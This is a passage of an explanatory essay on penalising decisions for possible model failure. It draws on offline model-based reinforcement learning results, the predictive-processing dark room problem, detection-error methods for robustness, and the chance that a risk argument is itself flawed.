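penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here *r* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, *u* is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ plays the part of *k*. (In this field, a state is the agent's situation at one moment, whereas Savage's states describe the whole world.)

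Yu and colleagues derive the penalty from an exact expression for how much a model overestimates a plan's reward. At each step, the model may predict a next state that is better or worse than the real one. The sum of these differences in value, with later ones discounted, is the gap between the reward the model predicts and the reward the agent will actually get. Calculating this gap requires knowing how the real world behaves, so they replace each difference with an upper limit. If *u* is never smaller than the true prediction error and λ is large enough, the penalized total is a lower bound on the true one, so an agent that maximizes it maximizes the reward it is guaranteed to get.

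The guarantee can require a very large penalty. If the reward for each step is at most 1 and the agent discounts each step's reward by 1 per cent relative to the one before, one version of the theory sets λ at 99. An estimated error of only 0.05 would then reduce a step's reward by 4.95, about five times the highest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues leave the choice of λ to the user. They train several neural networks to predict the next state, and set *u* to the largest spread that any of them predicts. This estimate comes without a guarantee, and *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues that existing estimates of uncertainty stay low for just those things the model has never experienced.

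Even so, the penalty helped. Yu and colleagues used 12 sets of records of simulated walking robots to compare their method with an earlier one that mainly differs in having no penalty. The average score was higher with the penalty in 11 cases, and in the other it fell from 56.0 to 23.7. In another test, a simulated ant had to run at an angle after the model had learned from records of it running straight ahead. It scored about 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without. The best run in the records would have scored 2,312, so the agent could still go beyond what it had seen, even with the penalty.

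MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends an imagined run as soon as the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in a gradual penalty, which lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. In familiar situations, the penalty grows with the estimated error. Entering an unfamiliar situation brings a penalty equal to the largest possible error in value and ends the run, so the agent can receive this penalty only once per run.

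*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) is close to the reading of F as failure without recovery. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid an area that it never enters in the training data. The model predicts that a car driving into this area will suddenly reappear somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore treat any situation in which the model's uncertainty passes a threshold as a failure, like a collision. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of situations like those in the training data fall below it.

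Their system then works out whether the robot could still avoid every failure from then on. If an action would bring the robot too close to the point where some failure is unavoidable, the system overrides the action. They tested this on a robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower, which can fall in far more ways than any training data show. In this system, no reward can make up for a failure, so *k* is effectively infinite.

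*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the gradual penalty to physical robots. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeats that training method with a model of a four-legged robot and several sizes of penalty. A larger penalty brought the agent's reward in its model closer to its reward in a separate simulation. It also lowered the reward in the model, because the agent avoided high-reward actions as well as uncertain ones.

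### Counting the same harm twice

An agent should not subtract a penalty for a danger that its expected utility already takes into account. If the company has thought of the generator and gives it a probability of 5 per cent, the expected utility is 80.5 for the plant and 79 for the lease, so it should build. If it also subtracts the expected error of its old model, which is 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 for the plant and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the lease, the values fall to 71 and 78. It then leases, although it has learned nothing new against the plant.

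Yu and colleagues' method avoids this in principle, because the expected reward comes from the model alone and the penalty covers only the gap between the model and the world. *WOMBET* (2026), which applies the same kind of penalty when an agent plans its next actions, also describes the result as a lower bound on the true reward. But a lower bound is a cautious figure rather than a best estimate, so an option that is sure to be worth at least 60 may well be better than one that is sure to be worth at least 75.

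The penalty also lowers the estimated reward whether the model's prediction is too high or too low. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) points out that if the prediction is already too low, the penalty makes the estimate less accurate. Its method keeps the predicted reward unchanged and gives less weight in training to simulated runs for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

If model failure would force a company to abandon its plans and retrain its staff, the company can include those consequences in its utilities, like any others. It needs a separate penalty only for what its model leaves out. Once the company adds the generator to its table, it should lower F, because its model now accounts for that machine.

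### Avoiding information

If F is the chance of seeing something inexplicable, an agent can reduce it by not looking. In the theory of Halpern and colleagues, an action includes a choice of which variables to observe. The governor could offer his bounty and count the snakes, or offer it and not count them. The number of snakes is the same in both cases, but only a count can contradict his model. With any positive *k*, the penalty favours not counting. A low v\* has the same effect if he sets ξ by what he expects to observe. (Halpern and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that an agent always observes her own utility, so he might still notice that something was wrong.)

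The remedy is to define F by what happens to the agent, whether or not she sees it. Counting then adds no penalty, and it is the better choice because it lets the governor withdraw the bounty.

This answers only part of the objection, because a penalty also discourages the agent from trying anything unfamiliar. The Aitions, who make an offering every morning so that the sun will rise, would penalise the one action that could correct them, which is skipping the offering. Under the formula with v\*, they might have a reason to try it. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, making an offering reduces utility by 1, and they discount each day by 1 per cent relative to the one before. Making the offering for ever is then worth 900. They guess that a discovery would be worth 1,000 in all. If they skip one offering and darkness follows, as they expect, they lose that day's value and return to their routine,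 for a total of 891. Skipping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a discovery exceeds 9/109, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a constant penalty, the same chance would count against skipping.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this drawback with a choice between two slot machines. The first machine paid out half the time. The agent had records of only that machine, and its models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second. With a large enough penalty, the agent played the first machine in all 100 rounds, however good the second one was. An agent without a penalty averaged over its models, tried the second machine and then stayed with whichever was better. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the second machine was the worse one, but much better when the second machine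 was the better one.

Ni and colleagues then trained agents on harder tasks without a penalty and measured the effect of adding one. The table shows average scores for different penalty sizes. A size of 1 subtracts one unit of reward when the models' uncertainty equals its average in the records.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, first benchmark | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
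| Walking robots, second benchmark | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours the agents without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit those agents. They also had some protection, since training ended any imagined run once its predictions became more uncertain than any in the records. On one walking task, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best cautious methods by other researchers also had higher averages on both walking benchmarks. The results are better evidence against heavy penalties than against small ones.

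Uncertainty should count for or against an action depending on the action's purpose. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use one measure of uncertainty in both ways. Their agent can still gather new data, so they add a bonus for going where its models disagree. They also discard imagined runs in which too many steps are unusually uncertain, so that the agent doesn't learn from unreliable predictions. In a driving simulator, the agent scored 476, against 375 for the standard method they built on, although its crashes were more severe. The energy company could likewise reward uncertainty in a small trial, such as a new tariff for 50 households, and penalize it in a decision it cannot undo, such as building a plant.

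Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that makes many attempts at a task, always from the same starting point, and sometimes reaches a state it had never conceived of. The agent gives the new state the average value of the states it already knows, without subtracting a penalty. If those are worth 2, 4 and 9, the new one starts at 5, and the agent corrects the figure as it gains experience. The researchers prove that the agent's average loss per attempt, compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero.

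The proof relies on what they call the homeland condition, that unknown states are very probably no better than the average known one. They compare the agent to a spacecraft leaving its home planet. The agent values new states at the average, even though they are assumed to be usually worse, because its initial estimates must not be too low. If it undervalued a state, it would avoid that state and never discover the error. Under the homeland condition, the average is high enough to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues show that a fixed fraction of the average might be too low.

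This optimism suits an agent that can try again. The four results in the company's original table average 77.5. If the company used that average as v\* and the lease had a 2 per cent chance of surprise, the plant would still rank above the lease unless the plant's chance of surprise exceeded 80 per cent. But the company cannot build the plant, learn that 77.5 was far too high and start again.

### The dark room

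An agent that cared only about avoiding model failure would look for a place where nothing happens. This is a well-known difficulty for *predictive processing*, the theory that the mind's basic aim is to minimize errors in its predictions. According to *active inference*, the version of the theory that covers action, people also act to make their predictions come true. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone ask why people with this aim don't sit in a dark, silent room, where they could predict everything.

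Hunger would drive most people out of a dark room, but it is easy to predict there, so it does not explain why someone who only wants to avoid prediction errors would leave. Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, evolution and experience have led people to expect to be in certain states, and most people would find being shut in a dark room very surprising. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, gives much the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

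Sun and Firestone accept that this can explain why people leave the room, but they think it explains too much. If people leave because they predict that they will leave, the theory could explain any behaviour by adding a suitable prediction. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized as empty.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that these predictions are not arbitrary. People confidently predict outcomes that are good for them, such as having enough to eat, and then act to bring them about. They learn which predictions to keep and which to give up. For instance, a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may discover that she isn't and lower her expectations.

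Sun and Firestone object in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that an outcome is good only relative to what someone wants, so optimism brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. People also try to prevent some of the outcomes they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash, but the theory seems to imply that she should drink more to make her prediction come true.

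Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent who wants to make few errors over a long period has to explore now, even if it makes more errors at first. Their mathematical version of the theory includes a term that rewards an agent for the information it expects to gain. Sun and Firestone answer that this doesn't specify how long the period is, and that some behaviour doesn't help with prediction at all, such as a dying patient taking the trip she has always dreamed of.

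The problem also arises for machines. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that, under the usual formula, would stay wherever it expected the least surprise. Changing one scaling parameter makes it prefer actions it expects to learn more from.

A rule that subtracts a penalty from expected utility has an advantage over predictive processing, because its first term still represents what the agent wants. But if *k* is large, the penalty can outweigh that term. Suppose an ordinary life is worth 90 and has an F of 0.2, while a life in the dark room is worth 10 and has an F of zero. The agent chooses the room if *k* exceeds 400, even if most of the surprises outside would be harmless. Under the formula of Halpern and colleagues, with a 0.2 chance of surprise, the agent chooses the room only if v\* is below −310. That would mean the agent expects surprises to be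 terrible, which is a sensible reason to stay in.

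## Whether a penalty for model failure can be tested

An agent that penalizes its options for model failure needs values for *k* and F. It is unclear whether experience could ever show that those values are wrong, because there are several obstacles to testing them.

### The units of the penalty

Utilities have no natural unit, so the company could multiply all its utilities by ten without changing its preferences. With the penalty, however, this can change the company's choice unless *k* is also multiplied by ten. Suppose F is again the chance of failure, 0.06 for the plant and 0.02 for the lease, and *k* is 300. After the penalty, the plant is worth 72 and the lease 74, so the company leases. If the utilities are ten times as large and *k* is still 300, the plant is worth 882 and the lease 794, so the company builds.

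A claim such as "*k* should be 300" is therefore right or wrong only relative to a utility scale. The company could instead state the penalty per unit of exposure as six times the utility difference between high and low demand for the plant, which is 50 on the original scale. That multiple stays the same under any rescaling, but another company has no such plant, so it cannot simply use the same number. If F is the expected error in predicted utility, the choice of scale doesn't affect *k*, because F grows along with the utilities and *k* is a pure number.

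### What counts as a failure

Suppose the company says its model has failed whenever something happens that the model gave a probability below 1 per cent. If it records only "high demand" and "low demand", and gives each a probability of at least 1 per cent, its model can never fail. If it divides the same district's demand into 200 equally probable bands, each band has a probability of 0.5 per cent, so the model fails every time.

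Counting only outcomes that the model rules out completely is safer, but the count still depends on how the model describes outcomes. A mild winter in which generators halve the company's sales fits a prediction of "low demand" but not a prediction of sales of exactly 80.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that walks along a corridor. If it arrives at the right moment, two lights come on and it wins a prize. The agent's model is too simple to predict that moment. It assigns each light an independent one-in-three chance of coming on, and so assigns the prize a one-in-nine chance. The agent relies less on the model when the model's reward forecasts vary more, and this worked fairly well with two lights.

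The researchers then replaced the two lights with ten without changing the task. The model's chance of a prize fell to 1 in 59,049, so almost all its forecasts were of no prize. The measured uncertainty fell nearly to zero, although the model was no better than before, and the agent did worse than one that learned without a model. Talvitie and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty by the gap between the best and worst results possible under the model, regardless of their probabilities. This measure is less sensitive to the number of lights, but it still depends on which results the model includes.

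### The option not taken

Suppose the company subtracts the penalty and leases, and 20 years pass without a generator. This does not establish that the penalty made the company give up a profitable plant. The company gave the plant a higher F because building one might have prompted somebody to invent an alternative, and it cannot tell from the years it leased whether that would have happened.

A single result would be weak evidence even about the option the company chose. If the company had built the plant and nothing had gone wrong, that outcome would be only 1.34 times as probable with a 6 per cent chance of failure as with a 30 per cent chance.

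AI researchers can get around the problem when a simulator stands in for the real world. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took situations that an agent had reached inside its learned model, loaded them into the simulator, and recorded what the same actions led to there. The company cannot return the district to the year of the decision and build the plant it chose not to build. It can look at a similar firm that did build one, but that firm's reasons for building may also have affected how well its plant did.

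### Failures that people notice

Suppose models fail for 20 in every 100 plants and 20 in every 100 leases. Newspapers report nine in ten of the plant failures but only three in ten of the lease failures. Someone who counts the reported cases will find failure rates of 18 and 6 per cent, and will set F three times as high for plants when it should be the same for both.

Science has a similar problem. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses retractions to estimate how often scientific papers contain serious flaws. In a large database of biomedical articles, journals had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the figure would be between 100 and 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even this higher range is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without anybody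 noticing or retracting it.

### Surprises that a designer has to invent

The company could also test a penalty on simulated companies, but somebody would have to include the generator in the simulation, and the company that needs the test has never thought of the generator.

An outside designer who thinks of a generator might include it in 10 per cent of the runs. The plant is then worth 71 on average and the lease 78, so a penalty large enough to make the company choose the lease gains it 7 on average. Another designer might imagine a new industry that moves into the district in 10 per cent of the runs and raises the plant's value to 150. The plant is then worth 96 on average and the lease 80, so the same penalty loses the company 16. Each result depends on what the designer thought of. The same applies to *The Learning Trap*, the simulation of clueless agents, because its code had to specify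 that an unfamiliar field might bring a loss of 50.

Such tests provide stronger evidence against a rule than for it. If a penalty does not protect a simulated company from a generator that the designer deliberately included, there is little reason to expect it to protect against anything more unusual.

### Models that the data cannot rule out

An agent can use data to set the size of one kind of penalty, the multiplier criterion's penalty λ for distance from the reference model. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* notes that the axioms behind this family of criteria do not determine how large λ should be. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, suggest choosing λ so that the agent guards only against models that her data could not easily have ruled out.

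For each λ, the agent first calculates the worst-case distribution. She then imagines a statistician who receives a set of data as long as her own. The data come either from the reference model or from the worst-case one, with equal chances, and the statistician picks the model under which they are more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that she picks the wrong one:

error = ½ × P(picks worst case, if the reference model is right) + ½ × P(picks reference model, if the worst case is right)

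It is 50 per cent if the two models make the same predictions about the data, and it approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart.

Suppose the energy company has records of whether demand was high or low in 5 or 20 similar districts. In its reference model, the probability of low demand is 20 per cent.

| λ | Worst-case probability of low demand | Error with 5 districts | Error with 20 districts |
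|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 46% | 41% |
| 50 | 40% | 30% | 16% |
| 26.3 | 63% | 17% | 2% |
| 20 | 75% | 8% | 0.3% |

The company leases if λ is below 26.3. If it decides to guard against every worst case with an error of at least 10 per cent, it should lease when it has 5 records and build when it has 20. It makes sense for the company to be less cautious when it has more data. The method also deals with the problem of units, because the worst case and the error stay the same if the company multiplies its utilities and λ by ten. The 10 per cent threshold is still a matter of judgment.

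Anderson and colleagues applied the method to investors with 200 quarters of economic data. In their simplest example, the worst-case model shifts the average of the economy's random shocks. The error is 24 per cent for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, 8 per cent for 0.2, and 0.2 per cent for 0.4. They conclude that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect, and that fear of such shifts could explain a substantial part of the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets. They report that the same λ can correspond to different errors in different models, so an agent who wants to be equally cautious in two decisions should hold the error constant and let λ vary.

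So far the data have come from an unchanged world. A second model could agree with the company's until generators go on sale, after which the plant is worth −100. Both models give the same probabilities to every record made before that date, so the error is 50 per cent whether the company has 5 districts or 5,000. The test cannot exclude this model, one in which the plant ends up worth −1,000, or one in which a new industry doubles demand. Its results therefore don't show how much the company should fear any of them.

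### Estimated error and actual error

In offline reinforcement learning, researchers can compare a penalty with the error it is supposed to estimate, because they have a simulator or further recordings to check the model against. Lu and colleagues did this for six penalties, including the one in MOPO, using models of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the penalty ranks the model's predictions exactly by their error and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

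In the first test, models trained on one set of records predicted what happened in others. In the second, Lu and colleagues trained agents without a penalty and selected those that had earned far more reward in the model than in the simulator, which are the agents a penalty is supposed to restrain. They then checked the predictions along those agents' paths.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other records | HalfCheetah, exploiting agents | Hopper, other records | Hopper, exploiting agents |
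|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across several networks | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MOPO's penalty | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first penalty is the most accurate of the three in every column, and the last is almost useless. For HalfCheetah, the better penalties were noticeably less accurate on the agents that had exploited the model.

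Lu and colleagues then added a third robot, Walker2d, and searched for the best penalty and weight for each of 12 sets of records, which came from controllers of different skill. The table shows the weight they found for each set, with the type of penalty in brackets: the standard deviation across networks (SD), the variance (Var), which is the SD squared, or MOPO's penalty.

| Records | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
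|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.64 (SD) | 4.46 (SD) | 0.21 (Var) |
| Mixed | 0.96 (Var) | 5.90 (MOPO) | 2.48 (SD) |
| Medium | 5.92 (Var) | 37.28 (SD) | 5.28 (SD) |
| Medium and expert | 4.56 (MOPO) | 39.08 (MOPO) | 0.99 (SD) |

The best penalty differed between environments. The variance did well in HalfCheetah but never in Hopper, although it ranks predictions in the same order as the standard deviation. The best weights varied partly because the penalties are on different scales, but even for the standard deviation alone they ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. The search also changed the number of networks and the length of the imagined runs, so the weights are not the only reason for the results.

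With tuning, the average score was 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. A rule that adjusted the weight automatically, with the same target in all 12 cases, scored 49.0. An agent that cannot try out its plans has no scores to tune by, so the automatic rule's result is more relevant to the energy company.

Recent tests give mixed evidence that uncertainty and error are linked, but researchers still often assume they are. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for example, describes the two as typically highly correlated in unfamiliar situations.

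Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the penalty from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*. The penalty measures how much five predictors of a four-legged robot's movements disagree. Over 100 steps, the length of the method's own imagined runs, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with actual error. But it was far too small as an estimate of the error. Only 4.6 per cent of errors were no larger than the estimate, compared with the roughly 68 per cent expected if it were accurate.

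One cause is that the software starts all five predictors from the average of their predictions at each new step, so their disagreements do not build up the way their errors do. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33 per cent. The predictors also share most of their network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part passes on to them.

A penalty that ranks errors correctly is enough for choosing the safest of several routes, but deciding whether a better reward is worth the extra risk also requires knowing how large the error is. Raising the penalty's weight can correct an estimate that is always too small by the same factor, but here the factor grows with the length of the run. Singh used one robot, one gait and about 200 seconds of data, and did not train an agent, so it is unknown how much the underestimate would affect an agent's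 performance.

Even an accurate estimate of a model's error may be a poor measure of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared the disagreement among a robot's predictors with how close the robot was to hitting something. Across about 50,000 situations, the correlation was 0.108. Disagreement was greatest far from any obstacle, where errors mattered least.

### Rules that change midway

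All of these tests use a world that stays the same. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) changed the world while a simulated robot was working. The robot pushes a T-shaped block across a floor, and three predictors forecast what its camera will see next. To measure the error in physical terms, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate the block's position from each forecast and compared its estimates with the true positions in the simulator.

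When nothing changed, disagreement among the predictors was a fair guide one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. It did hardly better than chance over imagined runs of up to 50 steps, which is how a planner would use the model. The next table shows the results when the researchers introduced a change partway through 200 runs. Each figure compares a changed run to the same run left unchanged. The last column is the gap between the forecast and what the camera showed.

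| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement beforehand | Gap seen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| The arm starts to grip the block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Something shoves the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

The shove was unpredictable, so the unchanged disagreement in that row is not a fault. But two steps later, when the predictors' inputs showed that the block had moved, their disagreement fell to 0.74 times its usual level. On the slippery floor, an alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of runs. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the block, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

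An agent that subtracted this disagreement from its reward would have reduced the penalty by about a quarter just as its model became nearly three times less accurate. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors, which used the block's position but not its response to the last push, where a slippery floor would show. Training more predictors of the same kind would not help, because they would all leave out the same information. The energy company would get a similar result if it asked ten forecasters who had never heard of a local generator, since they might disagree about the weather but would all leave out the generator.

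The experiment covers one task and one type of model, and the three predictors had much less training than the original version, though Khan and Šiljak checked the main explanation on that version and found the same thing. The gap seen afterwards between forecasts and results did respond to all three changes, which suggests that an agent can use it to find out that its world has changed. That helps a robot that can replan after every step, but it comes too late for a company that has already built its plant.

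### The chance that an argument is wrong

Another approach is to estimate how often careful reasoning goes wrong, whatever the subject. Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

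P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

The correction matters mainly when the estimate is tiny and the stakes are enormous. If the estimated risk is 10 per cent, a small chance of error makes almost no difference. Error could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

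A real case is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that the collider might produce "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into more of it. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

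The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it rests on further arguments that could also be wrong.

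*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would produce a disastrous black hole. Under the formula above, the exact exponent hardly matters, because any realistic chance of a mistake is vastly larger.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways for an argument to fail. The calculation may be wrong, as when one team's software for a Mars spacecraft used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The model may leave out something that the theory covers. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution. Or the theory itself may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew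 that radioactive decay was heating it. Kelvin's case is the closest to the energy company's, because checking his arithmetic would not have revealed radioactivity.

The company's table implies that the plant can never be worth less than 50, which is true only if the table is complete. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the table omits something important, and a 40 per cent chance that such an omission would reduce the plant's value as much as the generator does. The formula then gives a 6 per cent chance of such a loss, which is just enough to make the lease the better choice if the omission would reduce the lease's value as little as the generator does.

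The hardest number to justify is the probability of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no reason to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

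Somebody might object that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. This reply is less convincing for new technologies, because people can often think of a way for them to go wrong.

Independent arguments reduce the chance of error. If three arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But one state missing from the model can undermine several arguments at once. If three studies of the power plant all assume that households need a supplier, all three will fail when the generator goes on sale.

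### Error rates from past models

Past error rates are a better guide to a new model for some kinds of error than for others. People make arithmetic slips in much the same way whatever they are calculating. Ord and colleagues use mistakes in hospital drug doses, which occur in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, as a rough guide to slips in risk analysis, though they expect risk analysts to be somewhat more careful. Failures of models and theories vary much more from field to field.

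*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that this difficulty is normal. The engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a rough estimate of F when nothing better is available, but it does not make the estimate accurate.

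The company could improve its estimate by collecting long-term plans that other firms wrote before they knew the results. It should include plans that worked, and decide in advance what counts as a failure and how finely to describe the outcomes. This would make it harder to select only famous failures or to redefine failure afterwards, which are two of the difficulties.

Suppose the company finds 20 plants and 20 leases, and that something missing from the plan ruined five of the plants and one of the leases. The overall failure rate of 15 per cent is useful evidence that such gaps are common, but the five-to-one split is weaker evidence that plants are more exposed. If plants and leases were equally likely to fail, at least five of the six failures would be plants about 9 per cent of the time. The company would need about 370 plants and as many leases to tell a failure rate of 6 per cent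 from one of 2 per cent by the usual statistical standards.

Even that many cases would give only the rate for the period they came from. As with the Good–Turing estimate, this will underestimate the current rate if new technology has since sped up invention, and the old cases cannot show by how much.
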